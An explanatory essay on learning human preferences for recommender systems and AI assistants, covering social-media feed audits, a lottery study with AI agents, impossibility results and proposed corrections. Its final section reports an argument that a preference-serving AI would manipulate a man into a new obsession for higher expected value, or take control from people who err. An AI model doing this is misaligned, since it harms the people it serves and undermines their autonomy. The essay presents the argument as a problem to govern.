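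In a third experiment, the researchers tested how an algorithm's ordering of a list affects people's choices. White men who saw the films in random order favoured their own group by less than 1 point. Those who saw a list ordered by an algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured their own group by more than 4 points, presumably because people tend to pick from the top. A system that kept learning from these new choices would treat the effect of its own earlier ranking as the men's taste.

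### Prejudice in Facebook feeds

Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They compared News Feed, which ranked posts from a user's friends, with People You May Know, which suggested new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they put more thought into adding a friend than into responding to a post. The theory therefore predicts more prejudice in News Feed.

In the American part of the study, 662 people shared their screens with a research assistant over Zoom. They rated how much they wanted to see each of the first 60 posts that came from a person rather than a company, from 1 for "can skip" to 7 for "definitely want to". The assistant noted each poster's apparent race. Participants didn't know that the study was about race, and when the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race.

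News Feed ranked posts from people of the user's own race about 1.2 places higher than posts from people of other races that the user wanted to see just as much. The result was similar when the researchers left out posts by family members. Users showed no measurable preference for their own race in their ratings. If they rated honestly, News Feed had learned a bias that they did not express when asked.

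The bias was small in practical terms. About 60% of all recorded posts by people came from someone of the user's own race, and the paper's figures imply a share of about 63% among posts in the first ten places. An audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a similar gap of 1.1 places between posts by people of the user's own religion and posts by others.

The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know in either country. The American data rule out a preference of more than about 0.2 places for the user's own race, but the Indian data do not rule out a preference of up to 0.8 places for the user's own religion.

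The contrast between the two algorithms fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the algorithms differ in many ways besides how much thought users give them. For friend suggestions, the researchers also asked users how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted to add them. Users may know more members of their own group, so comparing equally familiar people could hide a bias. And because users weren't asked whom they wanted to add, the audit can't show that People You May Know did better at giving users what they say they want.

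The paper also reports that 44.7% of the posts people most wanted came from people of their own race, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts News Feed showed them and 59.9% of the posts they had recently reacted to or commented on. This is not strong evidence that people behave with more prejudice than they express. If 60% of all posts by people came from the user's own race, someone who responded to them at random would produce a figure close to 59.9%. The percentages may also count different sets of posts, because some may include posts by companies, and the figure for reactions comes from only about 100 people.

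It is also unclear whether more thought always brings behaviour closer to what people say. Agan and colleagues class commenting on a video as less automatic than letting it play. Writing a reply on X surely takes more thought than liking a post, yet Epstein and colleagues found that replies fitted people's values less well than likes did. Someone who spends ten minutes writing a rebuttal is acting deliberately, but she isn't asking for more posts like the one she is rebutting.

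### Can people describe what they want to an AI?

For Twitter and Facebook, the researchers treated people's statements as the better guide. Ellis and Huang tested whether an AI can do more with a person's statements or with their choices, and found a small advantage for choices.

The study's 267 participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Finally, they made 13 choices between new but similar lotteries. For each person, the researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the first 13 choices and another copy the prompt, and had both copies predict the later choices. Participants might receive the winnings from either agent's decisions, so they had a financial reason to write a useful prompt.

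| What the AI received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The choices' advantage of 3 percentage points is less than half a choice out of 13. But an AI that knew nothing about the person already got 65% right, so the prompt added only 6 points and the choices added 9. Two carefully selected choices were enough to match the prompt. They had to be difficult, because almost everybody answers an easy question the same way, so the answer reveals little about the person.

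A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the later ones. This is not significantly better than the AI did, which suggests that the AI made good use of the choices it had.

The results for AI-written prompts show that text can carry nearly as much information as the choices did, which suggests that the problem lay in how people expressed themselves. The AI's prompts averaged about 1,500 characters and people's about 240. The AI used words like "expected" and "value" far more often, while people wrote more about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. But the AI had worked out its descriptions from the choices, so the results don't show that people could have written such prompts by trying harder. The result also depends on which model writes the prompts. When the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better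 than people's own.

The choice-based agent had a larger advantage over the prompt-based agent for people whose decisions were less consistent by the standards of economic theory. For example, someone might prefer a certain \$30 to an 80% chance of \$45, but prefer a 20% chance of \$45 to a 25% chance of \$30. The second pair only divides every chance in the first by four, so a person who follows expected utility theory would not switch. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed no such reversals. Each reversal, up to the maximum of four, lowered the accuracy of the prompt-based agent by about 4 points and that of the choice-based agent by about 2.6.

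Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Someone who wants the highest average payout can say so in one sentence, but someone whose caution depends on whether a prize is certain would have to notice this about himself before he could explain it. This resembles the evidence on self-knowledge, where people were bad at reporting influences they had never thought of as reasons.

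People also couldn't tell which method worked better for them. The choice-based agent was more accurate for 46% of participants, the prompt-based agent was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the more accurate one, which is not statistically different from guessing. Most picked the agent they believed was at least as good, but their beliefs were often wrong. Letting users decide whether an assistant should follow their stated preferences or their past choices may therefore not help much.

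When an assistant has both the prompt and the choices, the underlying model can affect which one it follows. Ellis and Huang also gave both to Claude and GPT-5.4. When the prompt and the choices implied different decisions, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The researchers think this reflects differences in how the companies train their models, though they did not test that explanation.

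### What counts as getting it right

The lottery experiment defines success as predicting what people choose later, so a later choice never counts as a mistake. If a person shows the same inconsistency in both rounds, an agent that reproduces it gets credit. If her prompt asks for the highest average payout and she then avoids a risky lottery, the prompt counts as wrong, even if she would have been glad for an agent to follow it.

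This test could be badly misleading outside the laboratory, as in the case of the smoker. Suppose he buys cigarettes on 13 days, writes a prompt that says he wants to stop, and then buys them on 13 more days. An agent that learned from his purchases would have predicted all the later ones, while an agent that followed his prompt would have predicted none. The test would favour the agent that kept him smoking, whether or not he wants to quit.

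Ellis and Huang recognise this problem and leave cases of present bias and social desirability to future research, because people's true preferences would then be unclear. Lotteries are a sensible way to avoid both, since nobody has to wait long for a gain or a loss and people have little reason to boast to an AI about how they gamble. The experiment is a good measure of how hard it is for people to put a preference into words when they have no reason to lie and little reason to regret the choice.

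The designs of the social media studies have the opposite bias. They score rankings by what people say about individual posts, so a mistaken or insincere statement never counts as an error. Someone who says he wants more serious political analysis, but never reads it, makes the engagement ranking look worse than it is. The three studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Behaviour predicted further behaviour slightly better than people's statements did, and it failed to predict some of what people said they wanted. Neither finding shows which target is closer to people's considered preferences.

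### Why stated preferences reduced one kind of bias and not another

The Twitter and Facebook results conflict more sharply. On Facebook, people's ratings of posts showed no preference for their own race or religion, so a feed ranked by those ratings would have been less biased than News Feed. On Twitter, ranking by stated preference removed posts from the other political side but kept posts attacking it.

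Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate, whereas favouring one's own race may be more automatic. A white user may be sorry to learn that she scrolls past a Black friend's posts, while a Democrat who doesn't want to read Republicans may have reasons he stands by after thinking it over. If so, asking people what they want would remove only the prejudices they disown. A dislike they endorse isn't a flaw in the signal when the standard is considered preference, although it may still be bad for other people.

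Embarrassment could produce the same pattern. Many people would be ashamed to admit that they prefer posts from people of their own race, but few are ashamed of disliking the other party. The Facebook users also gave their ratings to a research assistant who was watching their screen, while the Twitter users filled in an online survey. Agan and colleagues reply that their participants didn't know the study was about race, and would have had to keep track of their ratings across dozens of posts to hide a bias. This makes deliberate concealment unlikely, but a user could still have been a little more generous to a friend of another race each time, without keeping count.

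The two studies also measured different things. A post from a Black friend might be about a birthday or a broken boiler, and the friend's race has no bearing on whether it is interesting. Milli and colleagues sorted political tweets by the side they leaned towards, so a reader who turned one down may have objected to the opinion rather than the person. Wanting to see fewer opinions one disagrees with is milder than racial prejudice, and a study that asked about birthday posts from Republicans might have found no bias.

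That explanation doesn't cover the attacks on the other side, which people seemed content to keep, though they may not have felt strongly about them. People had only three possible answers for about twenty tweets, so many tweets got the same score, and the simulated feed chose between them at random. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed contained far fewer hostile tweets than Twitter's ranking and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side. Readers must therefore have given many of the attacks the same score as gentler tweets.

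## Can a system correct for these flaws instead of inheriting them?

Switching from clicks to ratings removes some flaws and adds others. A developer might prefer to keep the data and correct for its flaws by working out how people go wrong.

### Modelling the bias

One way to correct for a flaw is to describe it mathematically and account for it when inferring what a person wants. Take the woman who watches a late film at eleven at night but would have refused it a day earlier. Suppose the film's pleasure is worth $P$ to her, the next day's tiredness is worth $-10$, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. She watches at eleven, so $P$ must be more than $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. A day earlier, the pleasure and the tiredness are both in the future and both halved, so her refusal means $P$ must be less than 10. A system that models her present bias can therefore conclude that the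 film is worth less to her than the sleep. A system that ignores the bias would need $P$ to be both above and below 10, so it would have to treat one of her choices as a random slip.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a system that infers a person's biases and preferences together. The system models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how steeply they discount the future and how randomly they act, and calculates how likely each would be to behave as the observed person did.

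In their example, an imaginary person walks through a small town to find lunch. She eats at a doughnut shop on two days out of three. On the other day she walks to a vegetarian café by a long route that avoids the doughnut shop. The system gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the detour to chance.

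When 50 people judged the same three walks, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that most people would agree with the system. Even if they did, that would show only that the system guesses as people do. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human guesses.

This method can correct only for flaws that the developer thought to list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what happens if the list omits an important bias. For example, a system that modelled temptation but not habit would mistake habits for preferences. They also mention attempts to learn people's biases from data along with their preferences, but these attempts have a deeper problem.

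### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

Suppose a smoker can choose a cigarette or nicotine gum each morning, and always chooses the cigarette. The table shows three explanations.

| Explanation | Value of a cigarette to him | Value of gum to him | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes what he values most |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes what he values least |
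| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the cigarette whatever he values |

Observing the two men on more mornings or in new situations would not help tell them apart. If a price rise made the rational man switch to gum, the anti-rational man would switch at the same price, because all his values are the rational man's with the sign reversed. Yet an assistant should buy cigarettes for the rational man and hide them from the anti-rational one.

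*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any set of wants could produce any behaviour, given a suitable way of choosing. So a system could know exactly what a person would do in every situation and still not know what that person wants.

The anti-rational smoker is far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule it out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists normally do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the rational smoker into the anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long.

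The simplest explanations also include useless ones. One is that the smoker wants nothing and just does what he does. Another is that he wants to do exactly what he does, which makes every choice he has ever made perfectly rational. A realistic explanation has to specify how much he wants to quit, how much stress weakens him and so on, which probably makes it longer. (This last step is an argument and not a proof. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation happened to be the shortest.)

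*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. With preferences, the choice does matter, because an AI system will act on the explanation it picks.

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone.

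Looking inside someone's head might help a little. In another of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob, who has been betting confidently. Her call fits two explanations. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has an even better hand. Seeing whether she was counting cards or watching Bob could tell us which is right, but only if we already knew what the processes in her brain meant.

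### How much does a developer have to assume?

A system can learn more about a person's preferences if it makes stronger assumptions about how they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what to do. If a system assumes only that the person's choices become about as good as the best available over time, it can learn which action they prefer in each situation, but not how they rank the others. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, which treats mistakes as random, it can estimate the full ranking with a known margin of error. But most of the flaws that matter here are not random mistakes of this kind.

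Other methods assume less about people's mistakes and more about something else:

- **Known goals.** A developer can watch people do tasks where everybody agrees what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that used the fact that drivers don't want to hit obstacles to estimate how skilled they were. This rules out the anti-rational explanation, because an anti-rational driver would aim at the obstacles. But the developer then has to assume that people make similar mistakes elsewhere, and a man's driving may say little about his smoking.
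- **Uncertain decisions.** Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. She must think that missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy person. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that a system can recover such a trade-off exactly, even from someone who doesn't decide optimally. The framework takes for granted that she is weighing the two mistakes against each other.
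- **Different environments.** *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their rewards, up to a constant. That works if the person plans as the model says, so it can't expose the anti-rational smoker.

To identify a user's bias, a system sometimes has to do more than watch. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users who learn more from good results than from bad ones. It finds that such a user can behave exactly like an unbiased user whose results are on a different scale. For example, a man who keeps going back to a restaurant may be ignoring his bad meals there, or the good ones may really be that good. Watching more visits won't show which is true. An assistant could book him a table somewhere it knows to be mediocre and see how he reacts, but that would mean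 giving him worse service in order to understand him.

Search engines show that a correction can work in practice. People click more on links near the top of the page, even when a lower link answers their question better. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers measured this bias with eye-tracking, and that search engines improved once they corrected for it. The correction assumes that moving a link up the page does not make it more useful, which hardly anyone would dispute. We have no equally safe assumption about whether a smoker's evening purchases express what he wants.

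### Discarding suspect choices

A developer could also throw out the choices that look like mistakes and trust the rest. Bernheim and Rangel proposed a rule of this kind for judging what makes a person better off. Under their rule, one option is better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

Suppose a woman sometimes chooses a late film and sometimes chooses sleep, but never chooses a lecture on tax law when she could have either. The rule ranks the film and sleep above the lecture, but it can't rank the film against sleep. It makes few mistakes because it doesn't rank options when people's choices between them are inconsistent, and most of the flaws are in those choices.

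The observer can reach more verdicts by discarding some choices first. Dropping the smoker's purchases on evenings when he passed a cigarette display may leave only choices of gum, which would imply that gum is better for him. But dropping his calm choices instead would favor cigarettes. So the observer needs a reason for discarding a choice that doesn't depend on disliking it. Bernheim and Rangel look for independent evidence, for instance from psychology or neuroscience, that the person misunderstood the options or wasn't attending to them.

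This correction could remove choices triggered by a cue or made without knowing a relevant fact. It wouldn't remove the choice to buy a watch to impress colleagues, since the buyer knew what he was doing. It also can't supply choices that people never had the chance to make.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues want developers to go further and infer the mental state behind each choice. They compare this to sonar, which uses the physics of sound to turn the timing of echoes into distances. Developers would use psychology in place of physics. Radiologists, for example, may make as much as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A system that learned from their diagnoses could give less weight to those made late in a shift, but developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

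For social media, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues suggest comparing more automatic behaviour, such as clicking, with less automatic behaviour, such as reading an article to the end. If the two diverge for some kind of content, the clicks on it are suspect. But the less automatic behaviour may still be biased. Suppose clicks score 8 for automaticity and favour a user's own group by 4 points, while finished articles score 5 and favour it by 2.5 points. If bias keeps falling in proportion to automaticity, it reaches zero when automaticity does. If it levels off below 5, even the most careful choice has a bias of 2.5 points. Both possibilities fit the data, so the developer needs a theory of how automatic behaviour works, and the researchers admit that psychology mostly predicts the direction of such effects and not their size.

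### Checking one signal against another

A system that has both kinds of signal can use one to interpret the other. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, with data from millions of Twitter users. They assumed that people almost never press "See less often" on a tweet they value, and used that button as an anchor to estimate how strongly every other kind of behaviour indicates value. The system learned that a retweet was better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply better evidence than a click.

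In a simplified version, suppose people never press the button on tweets they value, but press it on 10% of the tweets they don't value. If they press it on 4% of the tweets they reply to, then they don't value 40% of those tweets. If they press it on 1% of the tweets they retweet, then they don't value 10% of those. The system can then rank tweets by the probability that a person values them, so the developer doesn't have to guess how many clicks equal one retweet.

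The method inherits any flaw in the anchor. Suppose people find it hard to reject outrage, and press the button on only 2% of the outrageous tweets they don't value. If 40% of outrageous tweets are unwanted, people will press the button on 0.8% of all outrageous tweets. A system that still assumed people press it on 10% of unwanted tweets would estimate that only 8% of the outrageous ones were unwanted. The anchor also can't reveal a preference that people are deceiving themselves about, because they wouldn't press the button.

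A platform can use surveys to check whether engagement is good for users without optimizing for the survey answers themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues, in their work on the impulsive and the reflective self, suggest that a platform look at how survey answers change when engagement rises. The platform should rely less on engagement if users become less satisfied, and can make fuller use of its behavioural data if they become more satisfied.

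Return visits are another possible check. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a person who visits more often when she gets enough value from what she sees, and less often when she doesn't. Her interest also falls if she consumes too much at once. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of visits to separate value from engagement, on the assumption that worthwhile content keeps bringing a person back for a long time while impulses soon fade. This should help with clickbait, but less with flattery or an addiction such as smoking, which also bring people back.

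Finally, a system can ask people again once they have seen the consequences. This helps with rash messages more than with beliefs that nothing ever contradicts. Later answers are also biased. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which people came to value the option they had chosen more highly and the one they had rejected less, mostly when their original preference was weak. Someone who hesitated between two flats and now says she loves hers may be telling the truth, but her answer is poor evidence that the assistant recommended the right one.

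### When do errors cancel?

Combining stated and revealed preferences helps most when they err in opposite directions. Suppose a woman would, on reflection, like to go to the gym seven times a month. She says ten because she overestimates herself, and goes four times because she often feels lazy. The average is seven, which matches what she wants. But suppose a man would, on reflection, like to watch two hours of partisan news a week. He says four because he wants to sound committed to his side, and watches eight because anger keeps him watching. The average is six, which is further from the two he wants than the four he stated.

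Some systems recommend something only if both stated and revealed preferences favor it. If a bad article has a 10% chance of passing a survey and the same chance of passing a check on return visits, and the two errors are independent, it has a 1% chance of passing both. But if the same flattery gets it past both checks, the chance is still 10%. A system that searches extensively will also tend to find the bad articles that pass both.

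A developer should pair signals that fail for different reasons, such as a person's answer to a private question on a calm day and a purchase made with real money. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Both can also be wrong when they agree, because they may still share a flaw.

### Leaving the correction to the user

A platform could expect users to correct for their own impulses by ignoring what they don't want, which would train its algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much foresight this takes. In its model, a user decides deliberately whether to open each item, but impulse determines how long she stays. One kind of content is tempting and the other is more rewarding. The algorithm maximises time spent, so it shows her the tempting kind unless she refuses it.

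Refusing has a price, because the tempting items are still worth something to her. When other users' tastes push the algorithm strongly enough towards tempting content, she will refuse it only if the number of recommendations she looks ahead, $H$, satisfies

$$H > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_b$ is the value to her of a rewarding item and $r_a$ that of a tempting one. If these are 10 and 8, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If they are 10 and 9.5, she has to look more than twenty ahead. A less far-sighted user opens everything, and the algorithm in effect trains her.

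Shirali finds that a small button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even though pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose pressing it reduces the user's payoff by 1 unit, and tempting items hold her attention twice as long as rewarding ones. In the example with values of 10 and 8, she needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5.

The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly interprets their strategies, so real users probably have a harder time. It also suggests that users' own efforts to improve their feeds work worst for those who need them most, because someone who finds it hard to think past the next video is unlikely to give up several good ones now for a better feed later.

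### What would people want on reflection?

All these remedies are attempts to infer what a person wants from flawed evidence. A more ambitious approach is to aim for what people would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful AI would give him box B.

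Yudkowsky extends this to all of humanity. In his proposal, a very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agreed.

This would deal with ignorance and impulse, at least in principle. Its effect on self-deception is less clear. If the AI gives the imagined person true information about his own motives, his self-deception disappears by assumption. But if it only gives him more time and intelligence, he might get better at defending a flattering story. The Swedes in the park could already argue fluently for moral views they had just rejected.

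Prejudice that people endorse may also survive. Suppose a Democrat wants to see posts that attack Republicans because she believes most of them hold some extreme view. If few do, learning this might change her mind. But if she simply enjoys seeing them mocked, there is no false belief to correct. The requirement that wishes agree would cancel out the hostility between the two parties, since each side's wishes conflict with the other's. But it would not protect those whom nearly everybody is content to ignore, such as farm animals, if indifference to them survived reflection.

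Someone also has to decide what counts as reflection. Yudkowsky says this should depend on how people themselves want the AI to extrapolate their preferences. But those preferences about extrapolation may be as flawed as their others, and the AI would already need a method of extrapolation to improve them.

The method probably affects the result. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. The values people report can also depend on the order of the questions. So a person who heard the same arguments in a different order might arrive at different values, and there might be no fact about which were really his.

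The philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives properly, a fully informed person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to grow up Amish may be not knowing the alternatives, so nobody could know what that life is like and also have full information.

The impossibility result also applies to idealised preferences. To predict what the smoker would want after a year of calm thought, an AI needs a model of how he thinks and which parts of his thinking are mistakes, and it can't infer that model from his behaviour alone.

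### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of targeting preferences, and that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that these values sometimes can't be measured on a single scale. Preferences also change over time and between situations, so an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life has no stable set of preferences to satisfy.

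We already expect this of people. A pharmacist should answer the smoker's questions honestly, tell him about patches, and not phone him with special offers on the evenings when his resolve is weakest, and she doesn't need a theory of his true self to know this. An assistant under similar rules could still buy him cigarettes when he asked, but would not try to make him ask more often.

This seems the most practical proposal, because it rules out exploiting a flaw even when nobody can prove that it is a flaw. But negotiation can reintroduce the flaws. People who agree on rules in public may be signalling, and a majority may write its own prejudices into the standard. The idea of a good assistant also doesn't settle the hard cases. When the smoker has forbidden his assistant to buy cigarettes and then demands a pack at night, reasonable people would disagree about whether a good assistant keeps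 the promise or does as it is told. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda and say that they don't aim to give a decisive argument for any one thesis.

### Governing how AI changes what people want

A system that satisfies preferences can also change them, sometimes because that is the easiest way to succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen even if the system is almost certain about what someone wants now. Suppose it is 99% sure that a man wants the varied life he leads, which is worth 10 to him. It leaves a 1% chance that what he would want after being manipulated is what he really wants. It could make him obsessed with a simple game, which would lower the value of his life to 9 by his present wants but raise it to 200 by his new ones. The expected value is

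$$0.99 \times 9 + 0.01 \times 200 = 10.91$$

which is more than 10, so the system manipulates him. Putting an upper limit on how much any want can count would weaken this argument. But Armstrong and Mindermann add that if a person makes mistakes, a system that serves his preferences perfectly has a reason to take control away from him even without such doubts.

Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how AI changes people's preferences over time. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. A smoker may simultaneously want a cigarette, plan to cut down, think of himself as a rebel and value his health. They think even asking him which he prefers can change the answer.

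They propose that people's preferences should develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This development should also leave people better able to act when the future is uncertain. They consider some influence acceptable, pointing out that schools and public-health campaigns deliberately shape what people want.

These criteria would rule out the game, or at least the manipulation behind it, but they are harder to apply to slower changes. Suppose one assistant would help the smoker quit, and another would gradually persuade him that he was always a contented smoker. If he would be glad a year later in either case, a developer can't rely on his endorsement and has to judge whether the persuasion was fair.
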